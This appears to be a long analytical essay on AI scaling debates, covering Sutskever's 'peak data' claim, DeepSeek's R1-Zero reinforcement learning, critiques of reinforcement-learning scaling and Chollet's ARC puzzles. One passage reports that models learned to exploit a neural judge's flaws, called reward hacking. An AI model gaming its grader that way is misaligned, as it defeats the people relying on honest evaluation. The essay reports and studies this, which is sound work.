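Two years before OpenAI published its loss figures, Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining was reaching its limit. People took his opinion seriously because he had been an early advocate of scaling and was OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024. His claim was narrower than commentators' summary, "pretraining is dead", and he stated it differently at different times.

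### From OpenAI to the Reuters interview

Sutskever already expected a change while he worked at OpenAI. In an April 2023 clip from Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*, he said that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had come from scaling but that "things will change a little bit". He said large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure, but he still expected robust progress because many other parts of the system could improve.

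In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that aims to build a safe AI more capable than people. When it raised money that year, he complained that everyone repeats "scaling hypothesis" and "neglects to ask, what are we scaling?", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery*.

In *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (11 November 2024), Reuters paraphrased Sutskever as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The article does not give his exact words on this, but it quotes him saying that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery" and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". He gave no measurements, and the article does not make clear whether he was describing results he had seen at OpenAI, which he had left six months earlier, results at SSI or what he had heard from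 others.

### The talk in Vancouver

A month later, on 13 December 2024, Sutskever spoke at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The occasion was an award for a 2014 paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Google DeepMind, 2024). Vinyals is the Gemini lead who saw "no walls in sight" a year later. Sutskever reminded the audience that the original talk on the paper had ended with the claim that a very big neural network trained on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed.

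At NeurIPS 2024, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep increasing compute, he said, but data does not grow, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached peak data, but that the existing data would still take it "quite far". *Pre-Training-Is-Dead*, a blog post that reprints much of the talk, cuts the passage off just before that qualification. The fullest transcript is on a Chinese blog, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024").

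Sutskever named three things that might come next: agents, synthetic data and more computation at answering time, as in OpenAI's o1. He presented them as other people's speculations and was vague about the first two, saying that something would eventually happen with agents and that working out what synthetic data means was a big challenge.

### One internet and growing compute

The argument has three premises, the last of which he left unstated:

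1. Developers will keep getting more compute.
2. The supply of useful text will not grow, because there is only one internet.
3. Pretraining needs more text as well as more compute to keep improving models.

If all three hold, pretraining will stop being a source of progress.

Nobody seriously disputes that compute is growing, but a company may decide to use it for something other than pretraining. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which it pretrained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

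The premise about text is nearly true of the raw supply, which Epoch estimates is growing far more slowly than training sets. But the comparison with fossil fuel is misleading, because developers can train on the same page several times with little loss of benefit, while coal can be burned only once. Developers also had a lot of text left in December 2024, if Epoch's estimate of the usable stock is roughly right.

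The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the shortage would hurt, which depends on the third premise. Suppose a developer trains at 10^25 FLOP on 5.8 trillion tokens, can never find another token, and puts all further compute into a larger model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss if the text grows with the model | Loss if the text stays at 5.8 trillion tokens | Share of the usual gain kept at this step |
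|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 1.912 | |
| 10^26 | 1.880 | 1.884 | 86% |
| 10^27 | 1.859 | 1.872 | 58% |
| 10^28 | 1.845 | 1.866 | 39% |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss almost as much without new text as with it. Further increases help less, and no amount of compute takes the loss below 1.862. These results are extrapolated from small models and leave out repeated text and better filtering, both of which would help.

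At 10^26 FLOP, the developer with no new text would train a model with 2.9 trillion parameters instead of 0.9 trillion, so each answer would cost about three times as much to produce. A data wall would therefore probably hurt a company's margins before it stopped the model's loss from falling.

The argument therefore supports a gradual fading of pretraining over two or three tenfold increases in compute, not a sudden stop. This fits Sutskever's remark that the data would still go quite far. The loss of OpenAI's base models also fell steeply in 2026, more than a year after the talk.

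It also doesn't cover methods that don't depend on a stock of human text. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* made a similar point in reply to the Reuters article, and Sutskever thought so too. He told the NeurIPS audience that pretraining was only the first thing the field had learned to scale, and that the field would "without doubt" work out what to do next.

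### The brains of human ancestors

To show that a scaling pattern can change, he put up a chart of mammals' brain weight against their body weight. Both axes go up in multiples of ten, and the mammals fall close to a straight line, which means that

brain weight = c × (body weight)^k

where c is a constant and k is the slope of the line. Hominids, the group of human relatives that includes Neanderthals and *Homo habilis*, fall on a line with a different, steeper slope. With a slope of 0.75, to take an illustrative figure, an animal ten times heavier has a brain 5.6 times heavier. With a slope of 1.5, its brain is 32 times heavier. *An observation on self-play*, a post on LessWrong, takes the lesson to be that there are several scaling laws and that AI researchers have found only the first.

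Sutskever called the chart a precedent, but it doesn't show what to change in a neural network or how long finding that change would take. Methods can also help without changing the slope. The saving that Patel and Han measured from better text came from shifting the whole line, so later increases in compute are as inefficient as before.

Developers can also improve a model's accuracy by using more compute when it answers, but these gains diminish too. OpenAI published two charts with o1, one for training compute and one for answering compute, and Forethought notes that accuracy on both rises only with the logarithm of the compute. The researcher Shital Shah, whose comment *Pre-Training-Is-Dead* reproduces, thought that the two kinds of compute had to grow together, because a weak model can reason for an enormous time and still fail a hard problem. In his view, a better model can use long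 reasoning to produce text that adds something new, unlike the output of a simple prompt, and developers can train the next model on that text. If he is right, the items on Sutskever's list are parts of one cycle that still includes pretraining.

### "Back to the age of research"

Patel interviewed Sutskever on 25 November 2025 and published the transcript as *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. A year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. He said companies loved pretraining as a low-risk investment, because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, whereas money spent on research might produce nothing. As a result, he said, "scaling sucked out all the air in the room", and there were more companies than ideas.

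Sutskever repeated that the data was finite, though he said Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining with Gemini. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. The Chinchilla formula is consistent with that doubt, since going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the loss by less than half as much as going from 10^23 to 10^25 did. The formula does not show whether gains in ability would shrink in the same proportion.

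His main reason concerned generalization more than the supply of data. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", he told Patel. He described a model that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first when told about the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' scores on difficult tests. One explanation he offered was that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours would have the better career.

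Karpathy's point about the newborn zebra, that much of its ability comes from evolution, applies here too. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement, where a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours relies on abilities that evolved long ago. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution has had no time to prepare them for either, so he concluded that human brains probably have a better learning method. Programmers may be reusing much older abilities, such as language and planning, which weakens his argument. He also conceded that neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the human method harder to copy.

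Sutskever expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He imagined such a system as a very able 15-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it. Within days he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and not stall, but that something important would still be missing. This mostly repeated what he had told Patel, that the current approach would "continue to improve" without becoming what he was looking for, although The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described it as walking back his comments.

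### SSI and the interests on each side

Sutskever is building his company, SSI, on this view. He told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion and differed from its rivals mainly in its technical approach, which he would not describe. Patel objected that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that new ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system he helped build, ran on two graphics chips, and the first transformer experiments used at most 64. But he agreed with Patel that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more compute.

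In July 2026 Sutskever said that SSI now had research that deserved to be scaled, and Nvidia announced an investment that should increase the company's compute tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). He described the work as concentrating on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, in a statement quoted by the Russian outlet The Insider in *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап*. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an investor's claim that a first model was days away. The article's account of how the model learns relies on unnamed experts.

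Outsiders therefore can't check whether he has found a better method. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that SSI has no outstanding idea that OpenAI and Google DeepMind lack, and notes that secrecy would hide the lack of such an idea as well as it would protect one. Nvidia saw some of the research before it invested, but it also sells the chips, so it had another reason to invest.

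Sutskever, whose company has no product and a valuation of $32 billion, benefits if investors believe that the established method is reaching its limits. His opponents had as much to gain from the opposite belief. Reuters noted that the valuations of companies insisting on scaling had risen with the AI boom. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just released Gemini 3 when he said in December 2025 that scaling "must be pushed to the maximum", according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'*.

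Their positions are closer than the slogans suggest. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post that collects such opinions, quotes Hassabis as saying that his laboratory divides its effort equally between scaling and innovation. It also raises the question of where the field would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing new, since reasoning models and tool use both came after GPT-4.

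### What would end

OpenAI's loss record partly supports Reuters's report of a plateau. It has a long flat stretch, but GPT-4.5, released three months after the article, is an exception.

Sutskever's claim of "peak data" was also partly right. The supply of human text had nearly stopped growing, roughly as he said. But if he meant that developers' use of it had peaked, he was wrong, because the largest disclosed training sets grew again in 2025.

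His most famous sentence is too vague to judge as right or wrong, because he gave no date for the end of pretraining and "as we know it" could cover almost any change in how models are pretrained. Arcee's heavy use of synthetic text might already count as such a change. Pretraining in the ordinary sense has not ended, since OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all produced better base models in 2026.

### What would come next

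Sutskever's list of successors to pretraining has held up. Reasoning models spread to every leading developer, synthetic text became a large part of some training sets, and METR found that agents could handle much longer tasks. He deserves only modest credit for the list, because o1 had been out for three months and he attributed it to others. He deserves more for his confidence that the field would find something else to scale, at a time when Marcus and others were declaring it stuck. By November 2025 he was describing reinforcement learning as the new thing to scale.

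He also predicted at NeurIPS that AI systems would eventually reason, understand things from limited data and become self-aware. He did not say how or when, so the prediction can't be graded.

Sutskever's forecast of a system that learns as well as a person is not yet due, since 5 to 20 years from the interview is 2030 to 2045. His claim that today's methods won't produce such a system would be wrong if a developer built one earlier by scaling up those methods. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether scaling was responsible, because companies change many things between one model and the next.

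## Reinforcement learning and the warnings that it would stall too

When Sutskever called reinforcement learning the new thing to scale in November 2025, other researchers had been warning for months that it had limits too. Some found that it mainly brings out abilities the base model already has. Others calculated that developers could not keep increasing the compute used for it as fast as they had been. If they were right, the gains that kept products improving while OpenAI's base models did not would soon fade as well.

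### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The paper described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples from people.

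They started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and gathered questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check. Training then repeated one cycle 10,400 times:

1. The software picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, showing its working first.
2. A program marks every answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
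3. The program compares each mark with the average for the 16 answers to the same question.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the answers that beat the average and less likely to write the others.

The comparison uses a simple formula:

advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right, or none is, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. These figures exclude the marks DeepSeek also gave for correct formatting. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. Comparing the answers with one another makes that network unnecessary.

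As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own steps and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, with a jump late in training when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, gives 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, so DeepSeek appears to have revised the figure between versions.

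### Checkable problems instead of more text

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model writes its own training text, and the developer supplies questions and a way of marking the answers. By the settings DeepSeek published, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers to roughly 208,000 questions. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, that would be only 0.21 trillion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining text. A developer that has run out of web pages can therefore keep training its model. More web pages would not replace reinforcement learning, because they don't show the model whether its own answers are right.

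The questions have to be the right difficulty. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, and it learns nothing from the other groups.

The marking also has to be reliable. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws, a problem called reward hacking. No simple rule can mark essays or general advice, so when DeepSeek turned its method into a finished product, R1, it used a neural judge for those, but only in the last 400 steps of training. The researchers called scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks an open challenge. Software engineering also lagged, because its tests took too long to run.

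### Why longer answers help

Reasoning models use more computation on a hard problem by writing longer answers, which lets them split the problem into steps and find mistakes.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025, Ord, the philosopher who fitted a half-life to METR's data, inferred from OpenAI's chart for o1 that using 100 times as many tokens raised its AIME score from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent. He found that Anthropic's first reasoning model improved at nearly the same rate. He also compared that model with the earlier Claude model it probably came from. Reinforcement learning improved the score somewhat at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from answers about 30 times longer, because the training had taught the model to make good use of the extra tokens.

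Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o in science and mathematics to reasoning training rather than a much larger training budget. The gain was cheap for the developer, but customers pay for it, because an answer 30 times longer costs about 30 times as much to produce.

### Abilities the base model already had

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team led from Tsinghua University, asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. The model answers each problem k times and passes if at least one answer is right.

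Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Its average score on a single try is 5 per cent, but it will almost certainly solve both within 128 tries. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90 per cent and lowers it to zero on the other, its average score on a single try rises to 45 per cent, but the share of problems it solves within 128 tries falls from almost 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

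Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single try, in one comparison by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 tries. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already write, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

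Lucky guesses could produce a similar result. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model that guessed at random a thousand times would probably hit it. The researchers read the working behind the hardest problems the models had solved. A base model had solved 25 of these in a set of school maths questions, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. Programs have to pass every test, so guessing can't explain the programming results.

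The finding is solid for the models tested, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but its implications for the future are less clear. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't pick it out of 128 attempts, so raising a model's success rate from 5 to 90 per cent is a large practical gain even if the model learns nothing new. The gain also grows with the length of the task. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish 35 per cent of its attempts. A model that gets each step right 5 per cent of the time will finish about one in ten trillion, so the base model can't catch up in any realistic number of tries.

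Yue and colleagues described their result as a limit of current methods and suggested further scaling, better exploration and tasks with many turns as ways past it. They also found that training on a stronger model's answers did widen the range of problems a model could solve. In June 2026 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the developer puts the problems in a suitable order, called a curriculum. Order might matter because, under DeepSeek's formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves until easier ones have raised its chances.

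Some of the people who train these models accept much of the Tsinghua team's account. Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. This agrees with Pachocki's view, though OpenAI added in its post that progress in methods can blur the line between the two stages. If they are right, a better base model raises the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

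### Meeting the limit of total compute

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, the analyst Josh You noted that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1 and had released o3 four months after o1. The comparison almost certainly counted only the reasoning stage. Developers could scale up that quickly because they had started with so little compute. He cited an estimate that DeepSeek had used about 6×10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning for R1, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. For one of its reasoning models, Nvidia had used under 1 per cent of the original model's pretraining compute, and Microsoft had used under 0.01 per cent for another. Amodei had written that January that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains".

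If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the size of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Charts published by OpenAI and DeepSeek suggested that each tenfold increase in training adds a roughly constant number of points, a log-linear pattern. Growing tenfold every four months gives three such increases a year, while growing fourfold a year gives only 0.6 of one, so gains from compute alone would slow to about a fifth of their earlier pace.

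The starting point in You's forecast may be too high. The estimate for R1 assumed that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens in training, but the length limits DeepSeek published later cap R1-Zero at about a tenth of that. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would then have taken at most around 2 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. At the growth rate You described, starting ten times lower delays the point where reinforcement learning catches up with total compute by only three to five months.

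He did not forecast that progress would stop. He thought o3 was very likely still below the ceiling, and he allowed that better data or algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed. He also listed other ways scaling could fail. Developers might not find enough hard and varied problems, skills learned in mathematics and code might not carry over to less clearly defined work, and the experiments needed to find a good recipe might cost far more than the final run.

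### Ord on the price of each gain

Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that ten times the reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as three times the answer length. The charts for o1 cover a hundredfold increase in training compute and a hundredfold increase in answer length. The increase in training compute raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, whereas the increase in answer length raised it from 20 to 80. A chart for o3 shows the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as training compute grew 10,000-fold.

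Ord compared this with pretraining by using two earlier estimates that a model needs about 1,000 times more computation when answering to match a hundredfold increase in training computation, the usual step between GPT generations up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain, so matching that step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning computation. He attributes this to how little the model learns from each answer, since thousands of tokens may produce a single right-or-wrong signal, while pretraining corrects the model on every token.

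Developers got their early gains with almost no increase in total compute because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and follows Ord's reasoning through several tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, each of which yields about the same improvement.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total at this step |
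|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord pointed out that a chart xAI published with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected ten or a hundred times more reinforcement learning to bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which the easy gains would end. Another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production.

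The table's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the millionfold figure has much weaker support. It rests mostly on one school mathematics contest, and one of the two estimates that link it to pretraining comes from experiments with board games. Ord had to infer GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute from its scores. His curves also show only the effect of scaling up the same method, but developers keep changing the method, as DeepSeek did when it dropped PPO's second network.

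In May 2025, You knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for reasoning training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) provides a useful later test because it describes a model that began reinforcement learning without having seen any reasoning by other models. In some earlier cases, such as Nvidia's, the developer had complicated the picture by first training the model on a rival's written-out reasoning. Microsoft reports log-linear gains over thousands of training steps, with no early plateau, and the finished model scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME. But Ord's charts also show a log-linear climb, so the result fits his claim that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

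### The results of 2026

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, at 14 points a year. Progress at the frontier therefore did not slow in the year after the warnings, even though by You's reasoning the contribution from reinforcement learning compute should have begun to shrink. Either that compute was still growing very fast, or other improvements had taken over.

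The rise was steeper on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, scored 87.8 per cent. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set in between. The errors could have lowered the 2025 score, but not by much. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems and the best model had failed all of them, its score on the sound problems would have been about 9 per cent.

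OpenAI's table also shows how unevenly the gains fell between two of its models released in 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected set) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
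| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Among the individual tests, scores improved least in health and design, where no simple rule can mark an answer. A language model graded the health answers. DeepSeek's researchers and You would have expected this pattern if reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI does not say how much it trained Astra on each kind of work. The size of the 2026 gain also depends on the benchmark, since the score barely changed with Astra on a composite index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

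Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate progress because their designers need tasks that software can score as a success or a failure, and real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

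Newer models have followed Astra. Willison (2026) noted in November that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

### Other sources of the 2026 gains

These results aren't due to reinforcement learning alone, because the base models improved at the same time. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 onwards. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". gw (2026) suggests in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used spare compute to scale up quickly.

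AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on the Capabilities Index at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80 per cent.

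nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offered a different explanation that month. The growth of the index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but only OpenAI's models had sped up. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, by a similar factor. If coding agents caused the later change, something else must have caused the earlier one, because agents were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist thinks large-scale reinforcement learning may explain both, and simply reached Anthropic a year later. On that account reinforcement learning deserves more of the credit than METR gives it. The two explanations can also overlap, since coding agents could help a company to build the tasks and tests that reinforcement learning needs.

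A developer could separate these causes by applying the same reinforcement learning to an old and a new base model, then applying old and new reinforcement learning methods to the same base model. No leading company has published such a comparison, so estimates of how much each cause contributed remain guesses.

### Grading the three warnings

You's forecast has proved partly right. xAI reported equal spending on the two stages two months after he wrote, so for at least one developer, reinforcement learning caught up with total compute about as fast as he expected. He said progress might slow afterwards, but it has not slowed on the Capabilities Index.

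Ord's forecast of a jump or two and then the end of cheap gains cannot yet be judged, because companies have not disclosed how much reinforcement learning they used in 2026. His related views on scaling have held up less well. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* he wrote that pretraining scaling had stalled, and in his later paper he worried that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Within months of that paper, OpenAI's base models were improving faster than before.

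Yue and colleagues reported an experiment and gave no date, so their claim can't be graded as a forecast. It also hasn't been tested on frontier models. According to OpenAI, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, where the best earlier bound was 240. But the base model might still have written a proof that is new to mathematicians in some tiny fraction of attempts, so results like this don't show whether reinforcement learning added anything.

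### Two readings of reasoning models

Optimists cite reasoning models as proof that the forecasts of a stall were wrong, while critics say they show that pretraining was never going to be enough. The optimists are right about forecasts that AI systems as a whole would stop improving. In late 2024 Marcus thought the field seemed stuck, but it wasn't, mainly because of reasoning models.

The second reading has good evidence too. The clearest comes from R1-Zero, because DeepSeek held the base model fixed. The score on the mathematics contest rose fivefold with at most about 2 per cent more compute. A larger pretraining run would have used far more. Like the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss record, this result supports people who said in 2024 that larger pretraining runs alone would not sustain the pace of progress.

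But this does not mean that pretraining was a dead end. According to Pachocki, OpenAI developed reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes gets the answer right, and Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the base model determines which problems a model can solve after that training. The gains of 2026 came when companies improved pretraining and reinforcement learning together. A shortage of useful text would therefore hurt reasoning models too, though later than their base models.

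## Chollet's claim that language models could not handle new puzzles

In June 2024 François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, then working at Google, argued that language models could not handle problems unlike anything in their training text. He said a model can only retrieve methods it has already learned, and that making it larger gives it more methods but does not teach it to invent new ones. Chollet had published a test of this ability in 2019, so there are years of scores to compare with his claim, although people still disagree about what the scores mean.

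### Skill and intelligence

Chollet set out the argument to Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* on 11 June 2024. That day he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than $1 million for solving his puzzles. He described a language model as an "interpolative memory" that stores a huge number of small procedures, such as the steps for adding fractions. He said the model solves a school maths problem by program fetching, which means picking a stored procedure that fits and putting in the new numbers.

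Chollet defined general intelligence as the ability to master any new task quickly from very little data. On that definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much practice went into it. A child who plays passable chess after ten games has shown more intelligence than a program that needed ten million games to play equally well.

His example of fetching was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A system that had worked out the general method would handle every shift equally well.

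As a counterexample, Patel cited Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a dictionary and grammar book for it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Outsiders can't check that explanation, and it would fit almost any success. Puzzles written to be new avoid part of this problem, so the argument came to depend on them.

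Chollet said that scaling up deep learning would keep producing more useful models but would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly capable as a person. Like LeCun a year earlier, he called language models an "off-ramp". He thought they had drawn money and researchers away from better ideas, and that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

### A puzzle to solve

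Chollet named his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle uses grids of at most 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The solver usually sees two to six pairs of grids and has to find the rule that turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid. Here is a made-up example, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours.

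| | Example A, input | Example A, output | Example B, input | Example B, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 7 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 | 2 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 5 0 0 | 5 3 0 | 2 0 0 | 2 0 4 | 0 7 1 |

The coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns, so the answer has an empty top row, then 0 7 0, then 6 7 1. Real puzzles are usually larger, and each has its own rule. A solver needs only what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls core knowledge, such as simple arithmetic and the idea of an object, which children typically have before age four. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85 per cent, though Patel doubted that the paid online workers who took the test were typical.

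Patel also wondered whether the models struggled only because they read the grids as strings of digits. Chollet replied that a language model trained on some of the puzzles could solve slight variations of them, so it had no trouble reading the grids. He said it lacked a way to deal with an unfamiliar rule.

### Scores before o3

Language models hardly improved on the test in four years of scaling, going from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet gave these scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the organisation he and Knoop set up to run the contest.

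Other methods did better, and Chollet preferred one called program synthesis. It combines basic operations, such as "move" or "recolour", into short programs and keeps any program that gives the right output for every example. Two examples can be enough to find the rule, but the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 150 operations, there are 3.4 million three-step programs and 76 billion five-step ones. Chollet wanted a neural network to pick which programs to try, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose which moves to analyse.

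Language models turned out to be good at suggesting programs. Patel mentioned in the interview that two friends, Ryan and Buck, had reached 25 per cent on the public puzzles the night before by having Anthropic's Claude Opus write Python programs. Within days one of them, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached about 50 per cent with GPT-4o. The model wrote roughly 8,000 programs for each puzzle, and his software chose among them by running them on the examples.

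This works even when the model is usually wrong. If one program in a thousand is right, 8,000 independent tries will include a right one 99.97 per cent of the time. Software can then discard the programs that fail the puzzle's examples. GPT-4o could therefore produce the right rule for many puzzles that it failed when answering directly, much as Yue and colleagues later found with base models and maths problems. Greenblatt's result does not show that the model could solve new puzzles unaided, because ordinary software did the checking. The public puzzles were also on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents developers train on, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the answers in training.

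| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Direct answer |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | Direct answer |
| Jack Cole's 240-million-parameter model | by June 2024 | 35% | Extra training on each puzzle during the test |
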